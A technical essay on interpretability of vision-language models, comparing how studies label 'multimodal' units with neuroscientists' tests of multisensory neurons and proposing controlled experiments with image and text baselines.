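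| | At least 3 text tokens above 3 | Fewer than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 image tokens above 2 | Multimodal sample | Visual sample |
| Fewer than 5 | Text sample | Unknown sample |

The activations appear to be scaled from 0 to 10, where 10 is the unit's own maximum. The team define the unit's probability of being each type as the share of the 50 samples in the matching cell of the table. If 42 of the 50 are multimodal samples, they give the unit an 84% probability of being multimodal.

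The team repeated the procedure on InternVL 2.5 (8B), a VLM with 458,752 such units. The next table gives the share of units whose probability of being one type exceeded 80%.

| Type | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

About 19,000 units in LLaVA can be classified as multimodal with some confidence. In both LLaVA and InternVL, about 70% of units have no clear type. Xu and colleagues suggest that InternVL has more visual units than LLaVA because its developers emphasized visual data more.

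The percentages depend a good deal on the thresholds. An image in LLaVA takes up 576 tokens and a description perhaps 100, so five image tokens are under 1% of the image while three text tokens are 3% of the text. If a unit had no preference between modalities and exceeded its activation threshold on a random 1% of all tokens, roughly calculated, about 63% of its samples would be visual and only 5% multimodal. Real units clearly differ from this, since text units outnumber visual ones in LLaVA. But replacing five and three with other token counts could easily change the ranking.

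Counting tokens also excludes units that are active on very few of them. A unit that responds strongly to only one word per description is classed as "unknown". The team suggested that unknown units may be redundant, and tested this by removing the 14.6% of units most likely to be unknown and asking the model questions about images. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 58.9%, compared with 54.3% when they removed the same number of units at random. The unknown units matter less than average, but the model evidently uses them.

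A unit can also respond to both modalities without being labeled multimodal. If half of its top samples are visual and half are text, its probability of being multimodal is zero. A physiologist would call a cell bimodal if it responded to lights on some trials and to sounds on others.

Xu and colleagues found multimodal units more often in the later layers of both models, and visual and text units more often in the early and middle layers. They suggest that the models handle each modality separately at first and then reason about them jointly. The pattern fits that account, but it would also appear if later units merely recognised the same concept in images and text.

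The team also had GPT-4o describe what individual units respond to. To check each description, they had GPT-4o use it to predict the unit's activations on text tokens, and had Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in images, use it to predict activations on image tokens. For multimodal units, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.235. A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the variation in activations, so we shouldn't assume that a neat example such as the doughnut unit is typical.

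The more basic problem is that every sample contained both an image and text. A unit that is active only on text tokens is labeled "text" even if removing the image would halve its activation there. Physiologists would call a neuron that behaved this way modulatory. The "multimodal" label is closest to "bimodal", but a physiologist would want to see the response to each stimulus alone before calling a neuron bimodal.

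### Hiding the object in the image

Researchers can test whether an image affects a unit by changing the image. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this for 80 kinds of object, such as dogs and fire hydrants, in LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro. They generated pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used the generator's attention to locate the object. They then replaced the patches showing the object with random noise inside the VLM's image encoder. The VLM captioned the intact and altered pictures, and the team compared each unit's average activation over the words of the two captions.

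For each picture, the team kept the 100 units whose activation fell most when the object disappeared. A unit's final score for "dog" depends on how many dog pictures it made the top 100 for and how much its activation fell. The team treated these scores as degrees of membership in a fuzzy set, a set that things can partly belong to, and kept the top 20%. That left an average of 601 units per object in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro, or about 0.2% of each model's units.

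Of these methods, this one comes closest to the multisensory test of switching off the light while leaving the sound on, but here the text changes along with the image. LLaVA-NeXT wrote "a dog swimming in the water" when the dog was visible and "water with ripples" when it was hidden. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on the word "dog" and zero on every other word, whatever the picture shows. Its average activation is 5/6 over the first caption and zero over the second. The unit responds only to text, but it could end up on the list because the model wrote a different caption. Giving the model the same caption in both runs would remove the problem.

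The team have some evidence that images drive the units they selected. The units' combined activations on image patches outlined objects better than those of units chosen by Schwettmann's or Pan's score. But this measure pools all the selected units, so the set could include some that respond only to text.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also looked for units that represent question words such as "what" and "how many". For these units, they kept the image fixed and compared a question with a statement that contained the answer. Both kinds of unit together made up less than 1% of the total, but setting their activations to zero lowered LLaVA-NeXT's performance on questions about images by around 10%. Amplifying the activations instead raised its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

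The same study looked for one set of units by varying the image with the prompt fixed, and for a different set by varying the text with the image fixed. Varying both for the same units would have given the four conditions that an interaction contrast needs.

### The image and its caption, one at a time

CLIP makes it easy to measure responses to each modality alone, because it processes images and texts in separate encoders. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, used this to sort CLIP's features. Some of these were the entries of CLIP's final vectors. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. With I for a feature's activation on an image and T for its activation on the matching caption, their Modality Dominance Score is

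R = average of I / (I + T) over many image-caption pairs

R is 1 for a feature active only on images, 0 for one active only on captions, and 0.5 for one equally active on both. The team call a feature image-dominant if its R is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all features, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below it, and cross-modal if it is in between.

This comes closest to the physiologists' test for a bimodal cell, but its cut-offs are a weakness because they depend on how the other features score. The middle group will usually be the largest, whatever the scores are. If every feature scored between 0.80 and 0.95, each would be at least four times as active on images as on captions, yet most would still count as cross-modal. A physiologist would instead test whether each stimulus alone produces a reliable response.

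Averaging the ratios can also give the same score to features that respond differently. A feature with an activation of 1 on every image and every caption scores 0.5. So does a feature that never responds to both members of a pair, but responds to only the image in half of the pairs and only the caption in the other half.

An experiment on gender suggests that the image-dominant and text-dominant groups are meaningful. A classifier gave the original gender label a probability of 0.834 for images of people. Removing the image-dominant features lowered this to 0.785, compared with 0.815 for random features and 0.828 for text-dominant features. For texts, removing the text-dominant features had the largest effect, and removing the image-dominant features had none.

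Yan and colleagues open their paper by quoting a 2004 work on multisensory processing about the need to study how information from different senses interacts. Their score doesn't measure interaction, and it couldn't in CLIP, which encodes images and text separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) score CLIP's features by how similar the images that activate them are. Because this score uses only images, it cannot identify a multimodal feature.

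### Comparisons with another model, or with a brain

Some recent studies look for neurons that different networks share. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images. The paper counts any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention layers. A neuron is considered activated if removing it changes the model's output vector by more than a set amount on every test problem. The text model worked on arithmetic word problems and the VLM on geometry problems with diagrams.

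Of the 6,312 neurons that passed in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) passed in both. The team describe these as evidence of shared machinery that doesn't depend on modality. But the geometry problems also contained text, including the model's own written reasoning, so two related models writing out solutions to mathematics problems might share these neurons even if the diagram had no effect on the neurons.

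Removing the shared neurons reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, to zero in three VLMs. Removing the same number of random neurons reduced it less. The team conclude that the shared neurons are specific to reasoning. It seems more likely that the models could no longer produce usable answers. MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, and a model that had lost only its ability to reason should still guess some of them correctly.

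For a physiologist, the bigger problem is that the text-only condition comes from a different network. This is a bit like testing sound in one cat and light plus sound in another, then calling the cells that responded in both cats multisensory.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through FMRI-Based Neural Encoding*, compared models with human brains, but they didn't use the physiologists' tests either. They used fMRI recordings from 184 people watching film clips, and gave two VLMs, CLIP and METER, a frame from each second of film and a written description of the scene. METER, unlike CLIP, has layers that mix image and text information.

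Their "artificial neurons" are parts of attention heads. An attention head compares tokens by giving each one two vectors, a query and a key. For one position in these vectors, the team multiplied every token's query entry by every token's key entry and averaged the products. That average equals the mean query entry times the mean key entry, so it doesn't show which tokens attended to which. It therefore can't show whether an image token attended to a word, which might have been a sign of integration.

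Ren and colleagues reduced the activations in each branch of each model to 128 typical patterns over time and matched these to brain activity. Patterns from CLIP's image encoder mostly matched visual areas and those from its text encoder mostly matched language areas, while METER's two branches matched similar areas. They take this as a sign that METER integrates the modalities more. They may be right, but each frame was paired with a description of the same scene, so a pattern from text alone could track activity in a visual area. The results describe whole branches of a model and do not label individual units.

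The newest studies of open models mostly record activations while the model processes an image and text together. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly units' activations correlate across all the tokens of an image and a prompt. In *Taking Shortcuts for Categorical VQA Using Super Neurons*, Musacchio, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B for single activations that could be used to answer questions about images. They read a high value as "yes" and a low value as "no", and kept the activations that gave the right answer most often.

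A vote among the best activations in Qwen3-VL correctly answered 93.7% of new questions about whether a given object was in a picture, compared with 91.5% for the model itself. Musacchio and colleagues don't call these activations multimodal, but the term fits them better than it fits many activations that are called multimodal. The right answer to "Is there a dog?" depends on both the question and the picture. An activation that tracked only one of them could not reach that accuracy, unless the answers could be guessed from the objects' names. The two signals must therefore have combined somewhere, though possibly several layers before the activations the team recorded.

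### How the rules compare with the brain categories

Applying Colonius and Diederich's strict definition requires all three responses from the same unit. The table shows which of these responses each labelling rule uses.

| Why the unit gets its label | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Nearest brain category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It responds to photographs, drawings and written names (CLIP) | Yes | Only as pictures of words | No | Unisensory |
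| Its value at image patches raises the score of a word (GPT-J with BEIT) | Yes | No | No | Visual, with other inputs untested |
| Its activation at the last token directly favours the next word | No | No | Yes | None |
| It is active on image tokens and text tokens | No | No | Yes | Bimodal, without the single-stimulus tests |
| Its activation falls when the object is hidden | No | No | Yes, with and without the object | Any cell that vision influences |
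| It is similarly active on an image and its caption (CLIP) | Yes | Yes | No | Bimodal, with integration untested |
| Removing it changes the output of a text model and of a VLM | No | In a different model | Yes | None |

No row has all three responses from the same unit, so none of these rules can distinguish a bimodal unit that integrates from one that doesn't, or identify a modulatory unit. Some of the units with these labels may well integrate images and text, but the labels aren't evidence that they do.

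No published study appears to have tested the units of a VLM for superadditivity or calculated an enhancement index for them. Such a study could exist under another name, since interpretability researchers rarely use physiologists' terms. But the review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, November 2026) discusses both the additive criterion and multimodal transformers without reporting one.

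The review does describe such tests on much smaller networks. Researchers trained these on tasks like those given to animals, such as judging from moving dots and a sound whether something is going left or right. Some units were superadditive, others additive or subadditive, and researchers have also found inverse effectiveness and suppression of one sense by another. These networks pass signals only from input to output, so none of these effects required explicit divisive normalisation.

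Researchers have also removed units of each kind to see what they contribute. Ghosh and Butler report that additive units mattered more when signals in the two channels were frequent, and superadditive units mattered more when signals were sparse. This goes further than most brain recordings, because experimenters can seldom silence only the superadditive cells in a brain.

The tests work on these networks because each sense has its own input channel. An experimenter can set one channel to zero, leave the other on, and record the same unit in every condition.

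## What counts as an image alone, a text alone and both, when the inputs are tokens?

In most open VLMs, image and text tokens share one sequence, so removing the image also shortens that sequence, moves the words to new positions and changes how much attention each word receives.

The closest match to the brain experiment includes a picture and a sentence in every run, and varies only whether the picture shows the thing of interest, such as a dog, and whether the sentence mentions it. In most current models, the neuron's response also has to be measured at a text token after the picture, because no earlier token can combine the two inputs.

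### Where the two inputs can meet

CLIP encodes images and text separately, so no unit receives both, and the combined test is undefined. Painting the word "dog" onto a photograph doesn't add a text input, because it only changes the image's pixels.

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) compares models with fMRI recordings of people who read a word next to a picture, so the team still needed a combined response from CLIP. They added CLIP's image vector to its text vector, entry by entry. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a test of additivity would find the result additive only because they had made it by adding.

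In LLaVA and most later models, the usual order of the sequence, according to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), is system text (fixed instructions that open the conversation), then the image, then the question. Attention gives each pair of positions a score and turns the scores into weights. Before that last step the model adds a mask, which *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) writes for position i attending to position j as

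C(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

An attention score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so a question can't change activations at the image tokens before it. At those tokens, the enhancement index for adding a question would be exactly 0% for all 352,256 units in LLaVA 1.5, however much the model combined the image and the question at later tokens.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, confirmed this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent open model. Adding a copy of the question after the image left the vectors at the image positions unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Experimenters can use this to check their code, which has an error if adding text after the image changes the activations at the image positions by more than rounding error.

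Some newer models let image tokens attend in both directions, but this doesn't remove the limitation. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) describes how, in Google's Gemma 3, only image tokens attend both ways, and only to each other. Hugging Face's documentation, *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), gives the same default for Gemma 4 12B. Qwen3.5-2B uses linear attention in 18 of its 24 layers, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). These layers carry forward a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing a token with each of them, but the summary still moves in only one direction.

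Google's earlier PaliGemma is an exception. Its image and prompt tokens can all attend to one another, so image tokens can "lookahead" at the task (*PaliGemma*, 2024). Enhancement at an image position is therefore possible, though it may be small. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) found that PaliGemma's image positions attend mainly to other image positions, and that attention between the modalities is negligible until the last layers. A search for enhancement at image positions should probably start in those layers.

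Other designs use cross-attention, in which dedicated layers let one stream of tokens draw on another. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the example of Flamingo, where text positions attend to image vectors outside the language model's sequence. Adding an image therefore doesn't lengthen the text. LXMERT and ViLBERT keep two streams that attend to each other, so words can affect a unit in the image stream even though that unit never processes them.

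| Design | Examples | Can text after the image change image positions? | Can the image change text positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | CLIP, ALIGN | No | No |
| One sequence, backward attention | LLaVA 1.5, Qwen3-VL | No | Yes, if the image comes first |
| One sequence, two-way attention within the image | Gemma 3, Gemma 4 12B | No | Yes, if the image comes first |
| One sequence, two-way attention throughout | PaliGemma, ViLT, VisualBERT | Yes | Yes |
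| Cross-attention from text to image | Flamingo | The language model has no image positions | Yes |
| Cross-attention in both directions | LXMERT, ViLBERT | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter could get around the backward mask by putting the question before the image. When Abhinandan and colleagues did this, the image vectors' average similarity to those for the image alone fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. But most model cards recommend putting the image first. On NaturalBench, a set of paired questions about images, reversing the order lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 35.1% to 27.0% and led LLaVA 1.5 to answer "Yes" to everything. The reversed order is a useful second experiment on Qwen3-VL, but results on LLaVA would mostly reflect its failure to do the task.

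### Which token to record from

A unit has an activation at every token, so its responses to the image alone, the text alone and both need to come from comparable tokens. Text positions are the obvious choice, and an experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B supports it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave the model a ruined image but replaced its activations at the text positions with those from a run with the intact image. The model then answered correctly in most cases, so most of the image information it needed had already reached the text positions.

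The word "dog" is a natural place to record a neuron's activation, but an image-only run doesn't contain the word. One solution is to ask "Is there a dog in the picture?" in some runs and "Is there a thing in the picture?" in others. When the picture shows a dog and the question uses "thing", the information about the dog comes only from the image. The two nouns should have the same number of tokens, so "doughnuts", which LLaVA's tokenizer splits into four, would be a poor match for "thing".

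Recording at the noun treats the two inputs unequally, because the word enters the vector directly while the image arrives through attention. Recording at the question mark is fairer, because both inputs have to arrive through attention and the token is the same in every condition, but it misses units that are active only on the noun. The model computes every activation anyway, so an experimenter can record at both positions.

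### What stands in for a missing picture

A physiologist can remove a cat's visual input by switching off the light, and cats are used to the dark. The nearest equivalent for a VLM isn't obvious, and each candidate removes something different.

| In place of the dog photograph | What it keeps | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The text | Length, positions and competition for attention |
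| A black, white or grey rectangle | The number and positions of image tokens | Removes the whole scene, and is rare in training data |
| Random noise | The number and positions of image tokens | Adds a texture that photographs don't have |
| Zeros or an average vector at every image token | The number and positions of image tokens | Bypasses the vision encoder with vectors that no photograph produces |
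| The same image tokens in shuffled order | The vectors themselves | Scrambles the layout but leaves the dog's tokens in |
| An unrelated photograph | A natural image | Adds a new subject |
| The same photograph with the dog painted out | The scene, and the number of tokens | May leave clues, such as a lead, or traces of the retouching |

Leaving out the image works better for some models than for others. LLaVA's language model was trained on text well before it was trained with images, so text alone is a normal input for it. LXMERT can't run without an image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image as its "no image" condition for all models because some of them require an image.

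Mixing baselines makes results hard to compare. When Bavaresco and colleagues tested models on text without the pictures, similarity to brain recordings dropped sharply for CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA, but barely changed for LXMERT and IDEFICS2. LXMERT received random noise while the others received no image, so its stability may partly reflect the baseline. IDEFICS2 was also stable, but it received no image, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. CLIP's drop doesn't show that any unit responded differently, because the team had left out the image vector that they otherwise added to the text vector.

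A blank image evidently acts as a stimulus in its own right. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that attaching a white rectangle to a request clearly shifted models' willingness to answer in 17 of 22 settings, and that filler text of the same length mostly had a different effect. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 to steer a simulated rover. The model chose "stop" on 81.6% of steps with the camera image and on all 5,000 steps with a blank image.

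The kind of blank can matter too. In the Qwen3-VL-4B experiment, accuracy on recognition questions was 81.9% when the ruined image was noise and 91.7% when it was black or white. On questions about relations and locations, the choice changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less, so an experimenter who tried only those questions would have concluded that the baselines are interchangeable.

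*Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) makes noise more like the photograph by matching the photograph's average and spread in each colour channel. The paper sensibly doesn't assume that this removes every visual signal, since the matched noise still carries the photograph's overall colour. A green tint alone might activate a unit for lawns.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compares four replacements for LLaVA 1.5's visual features, using a method meant to reduce false descriptions by contrasting the model's output with and without the image. Zeros and a vector trained to represent "no visual input" worked about equally well, while shuffled tokens and noise worked less well. These results rank the replacements by how useful a contrast they gave, but a good baseline for a multisensory test should disturb the response to the word as little as possible.

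Replacing vectors also requires knowing every place where the image enters the model. Qwen3-VL adds features from three levels of its vision encoder to the first three layers of its language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). IBM's Granite models also add visual features at several layers (*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, 2026). If an experimenter sets only the input tokens to zero, the image features added at later points still reach the model.

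*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) defends using a black frame instead of blocking attention to the image tokens, because blocking removes the tokens along with their content. It acknowledges that a black frame is unlike the training data, but argues that the resulting bias is the same in every condition and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. This holds for ranking conditions that share a baseline, but not when the size of the response to the word alone matters. Suppose a unit's activation at the question mark is 3.0 with the photograph and the word "dog", 2.0 with the word and no image, and 1.2 with the word and a black frame. The photograph adds 1.0 relative to no image and 1.8 relative to the black frame.

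Painting the dog out seems the best main baseline, because the runs then differ in little but the dog. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses photographs with exactly one object removed and the background filled in, and checks whether the model can still detect the missing object from its surroundings. An experimenter should discard any photograph where it can, then repeat the main comparison with no image or matched noise as the baseline. If the result changes with the baseline, it can't yet be attributed to the dog.

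### The text that is always there

A run with "only" an image still contains the system text and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These can alter activations at the image positions because the system text comes first. Abhinandan and colleagues found that with the system text in front, the image vectors had an average similarity of 0.91 to those for the image with nothing around it. Putting the question in front as well lowered this to 0.86. They describe the change from the system text as small, but it accounts for nearly two thirds of the total drop.

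It is better to keep the template identical in every run and count its effect as part of the baseline, much as physiologists do with spontaneous firing, than to remove it. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) found that the system text, which contains little information, receives most of the attention while models of this kind write their answers. In the deeper layers, most of the attention goes to a few tokens within that text. Without them, that attention would have to go elsewhere, and activations throughout the model might change.

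The neutral noun needs to be chosen as carefully as the blank image, because "thing" has its own meaning and a unit might respond to it. Testing several neutral nouns, such as "thing", "item" and "object", would show whether the choice affects the result.

### Making a stimulus weaker

Physiologists test for inverse effectiveness by dimming the light and turning down the sound. Images also have brightness, but it has no fixed relation to how strongly an image activates a unit, and words have no comparable property. A substitute for intensity should gradually weaken the evidence for a concept such as "dog" without changing the number of tokens, and ideally work for both images and text.

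Lowering a photograph's contrast should have almost no effect on at least one model, Gemma 4 12B, though it looks like the closest counterpart to dimming a light. The model has no vision encoder. It takes the 6,912 raw pixel values in each patch, subtracts their average and divides by their spread, as Hugging Face describes. Lowering contrast across the whole photograph shrinks each pixel's difference from the average and the spread by the same factor, so the change cancels out. A unit would respond almost the same to a faint dog as to a vivid one, so varying contrast could not test for inverse effectiveness. Models with encoders also rescale their values at many points, so an experimenter would first have to measure whether contrast affects the unit.

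Blurring an image doesn't change the number of tokens, but it changes what the image appears to show. A slightly blurred dog is still recognizable, while a very blurred one could be a sheep or a brown cushion. Vaguer wording has a similar problem. Replacing "dog" with "pet" and then "animal" weakens the evidence for a dog, but a unit that represents animals in general might respond more strongly at each step.

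Covering part of the picture is easy to do in steps, but its effect depends on where the dog is. *Seeing without Looking* blacks out the top half of the image at the first level and the bottom-left quarter as well at the second, so a dog lying in the bottom-right corner would remain in full view at both. Covering the dog's patches avoids this, but in LLaVA the vision encoder passes information between patches, so covering them after the encoder leaves traces of the dog in the surrounding tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* tests for such traces by extending the mask to neighbouring tokens. In Gemma 4 12B, each patch enters the language model with only its own pixels, so hiding the dog's patches at the input should leave fewer traces.

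Some models can represent the same image with fewer tokens. Gemma 4 12B, for example, can use 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. Abhinandan and colleagues varied the number of tokens in Qwen3-VL by changing the image's resolution. When the question came last, accuracy rose with the number of tokens until the image was legible, then levelled off. A neuron's response similarly saturates as a light gets brighter. But this method changes the length of the sequence as well as the quality of the image.

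Mixing in noise is more promising. The formula in *Seeing without Looking* is

I′ = (1 − p) I + p N

where I is the image, N is random noise and p sets the proportion, with levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The number of tokens stays the same, and the dog gradually becomes harder to make out. This is closer to the foggy scenes that experimenters showed to monkeys than to a dim light, because it makes the evidence less reliable.

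Multiplying the token vectors by a number below 1 would work for both images and text, but it would change the stimulus rather than simply weaken it. The language models in LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma divide each vector by its own size before every attention and feed-forward step, so halving a vector makes no difference to the first of these steps. Each layer then adds its output to the halved vector, so later layers receive a vector that earlier ones have altered more, relative to its size.

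An input can also be blocked or weakened through attention. Abhinandan and colleagues stopped the answer position from drawing on the question by adding −∞ to the attention scores between them. Adding −0.69 to the scores for the image tokens would halve their weights relative to everything else, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. The tokens and their positions would stay the same, and at the question mark the method can be applied to the noun as well. However, it weakens the path from the stimulus to the unit, not the stimulus itself.

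Noise mixing and weaker attention fail in different ways, so inverse effectiveness would be more convincing if it appeared with both. The experimenter should choose the levels of each in advance, because activations vary from photograph to photograph, and sorting photographs into "weak" and "strong" by the activations they produced would bring back regression to the mean.

### Length and position

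A photograph adds far more tokens than a question. In one set of Qwen3-VL prompts, the image took up 2,305 tokens on average, while the system text and question together took up about 65. Attention weights at a position add up to 1, so adding the image leaves less weight for the text. If every token had the same score, each text token's share would fall from 1.5% to 0.04%. A unit's activation at the question mark could then fall just because the text received less attention, and a physiologist would count that fall as depression under the usual formula.

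The actual loss is smaller than this, because image tokens receive much less attention than you would expect from their number. The loss may also fall partly on the system text, in which case the words of the question would lose little.

The obvious control is to replace the image with filler text of the same length, but text and image tokens don't receive attention equally. When Shanbhag and colleagues replaced some of PaliGemma's image vectors with the most similar text vectors, those positions received more attention in early, middle and late layers. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, so the difference must come from the kind of token. But the meaning may have changed. In the GPT-J model that Schwettmann and colleagues studied, the text tokens closest to an image's vectors were no more related to the picture than those closest to random vectors. Either way, filler text receives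 a different share of attention than the image it replaces.

Inputs of equal length can also differ in their tokens' positions. LLaVA 1.5 numbers its tokens one after another, so removing a picture moves the question 576 places closer to the system text. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains, all of an image's tokens share one time number and differ only in their row and column. A 24-by-24 image therefore moves the text after it by about 24 places, while 576 filler tokens would move it by 576.

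In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Filler between the picture and the question could push the picture out of range in those layers, and the loss of the picture's effect would look like a failure to integrate the two.

There is some evidence that small differences in length are harmless. Abhinandan and colleagues inserted 5, 40 or 120 padding tokens after a question that preceded the image, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. But accuracy is a coarser measure than one unit's activation, and 120 tokens is a small fraction of 2,305. Painting the dog out avoids most of these problems, because every run has the same number of image tokens in the same positions.

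### Two pictures or two sentences

Even with the input length fixed, a unit might respond more to a dog photograph and the word "dog" together than to either alone because the input contains two signs of a dog. Physiologists checked for this by presenting two lights together, which rarely produced any enhancement in the cat's colliculus. Tests on a model need the same within-modal control for both images and text.

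For text, the experimenter can put a sentence such as "My neighbour has a dog" between the painted-out photograph and the question. If this raises the unit's activation at the question mark as much as the dog photograph does, the effect comes from repeating the idea, not from combining modalities. The comparison run needs a sentence of equal length that doesn't mention a dog, such as "My neighbour has a car".

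For images, the experimenter can compare two photographs of the same dog with a version of the pair in which only one photograph contains the dog. If the dogs differed, the two images would depict two animals, while the photograph and the word refer to one. The experiment with two lights has the same weakness. LLaVA 1.5 was built for single images, so this control is better suited to models such as Qwen3-VL.

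The order of the image and text also has to stay fixed. Abhinandan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the same images and questions in both orders. Accuracy was 37.4% with the image first and 35.4% with the question first.

### Pictures and words that don't match

A light and a sound can coincide in space and time. Tokens have no location in a room and no time of arrival, so the closest counterpart is an image and a text that agree in content. For example, a photograph of a dog matches the word "dog" but not "teapot".

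The mismatch between an image and a text can be slight or complete. de Curtò and colleagues replaced the true camera frame with another from the same driving scenario or with one from a different scenario. A test using the word "dog" could pair it first with a photograph of a wolf and then with one of a teapot. If enhancement faded as the mismatch grew, it would resemble the loss of enhancement in multisensory neurons as a loudspeaker moves away from a light.

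The parallel is limited because a collicular cell can register that a light and a sound come from the same place without identifying either, whereas agreement between a photograph and a word depends on what both of them mean. A unit could also respond to the agreement itself, with high activation whenever the picture contains the object named in the question, whether that is a dog or a teapot. Stein and colleagues would call this cross-modal matching, not integration.

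Phrasing the text as a question also makes the mismatched runs less strange. Captions in training data usually describe their pictures, so a photograph of a dog captioned "a teapot" would be unusual, but "Is there a teapot in the picture?" is an ordinary question whether or not the picture contains one.

### The conditions for a dog

The table lists runs for a model that takes the image before the text. Every question has the form "Is there a … in the picture?", and the experimenter records each unit's activation at the noun and at the question mark.

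| Condition | Picture | Noun in the question | Counterpart or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | A dog in a park | thing | Light alone |
| Text only | The same park, dog painted out | dog | Sound alone |
| Both | A dog in a park | dog | Light and sound together |
| Neither | The same park, dog painted out | thing | Spontaneous firing |
| No picture | None | dog, then thing | The effect of having any picture |
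| Noise | Noise matched to the photograph | dog, then thing | A second baseline |
| Mismatched text | A dog in a park, then with the dog painted out | teapot | Stimuli from different places |
| Mismatched image | A teapot | dog, then thing | Stimuli from different places |
| Two images | Two photographs, with the dog in both or in only one | thing | Two lights |
| Two texts | Dog painted out | dog, after a sentence about a dog or a car | Two sounds |
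| Weak image | The dog photograph mixed with noise at fixed levels | dog, then thing | A dimmer light |
| Weak text | Both park photographs, with less attention to the noun | dog, then thing | A quieter sound |

The first four rows are the core of the experiment because they supply the two single responses, the combined response and the baseline that the interaction contrast requires, all with the same number of tokens. The weak-image row also needs the painted-out photograph mixed with the same noise, so that each level has its own baseline.

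"Alone" has a narrower meaning here than in the laboratory. The image-only run still includes the question, and the text-only run still includes a picture of the park. A unit that responds to parks, or to questions about pictures, will therefore be active in all four core runs, and its activity will count as baseline. A text-only run with no picture is also worth running, but any difference it shows could come from the missing park or the missing image tokens as easily as from the missing dog.

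Repeating a run would add no information, so the variation needed for a statistical test has to come from different dogs, parks and wordings. With 200 photographs, filling the whole table would take a few thousand runs.

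## Does superadditivity mean the same thing for an artificial activation?

Superadditivity does not mean the same thing for an artificial activation, because a model unit can meet the criterion for superadditivity just by adding its inputs and applying a threshold. Such a unit would pass as easily with two sentences as with a photograph and a sentence, whereas cells in the superior colliculus rarely show enhancement with two lights. Some units multiply their inputs, but the sign of their activation depends on an arbitrary choice of signs in the weights, so the same behaviour can count as enhancement or depression.

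### Addition and a threshold

Take a unit that adds a contribution v from the image and a contribution t from the text, subtracts a threshold of 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

a = max(0, v + t − 1)

The table shows its responses when the two contributions are equal.

| Each input | Response to one | Response to both | Excess over the sum | Enhancement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
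| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Undefined |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 200% |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 111% |

The unit is superadditive in every row, and its enhancement index falls as the inputs get stronger, which is inverse effectiveness. In the last two rows, the threshold lowers each single response by 1, and so their sum by 2, but it lowers the combined response by only 1. In the first row, neither input reaches the threshold alone. These results don't depend on where v and t come from, so two sentences that contributed 2 each would also give single responses of 1 and a combined response of 3.

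The result does depend on whether the two inputs' contributions have the same sign. If the photograph contributes 5 and the text −2, the unit outputs 4 for the photograph, 0 for the text and 2 for both, which is subadditive. In a unit like this, the combined response is never subadditive when the contributions have the same sign and never superadditive when they have opposite signs.

Neurons have thresholds too, and these may explain much of the superadditivity in brains. In *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024) simulated single spiking units with two input channels, varying the strength of the connections, the firing rate of the inputs and how quickly each unit lost its charge. Weaker inputs made the units more superadditive, and 60% of the units changed category as the inputs varied. They treat additivity as a proxy for these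 three properties, which are harder to measure in a brain. They also note that both channels could belong to the same sense.

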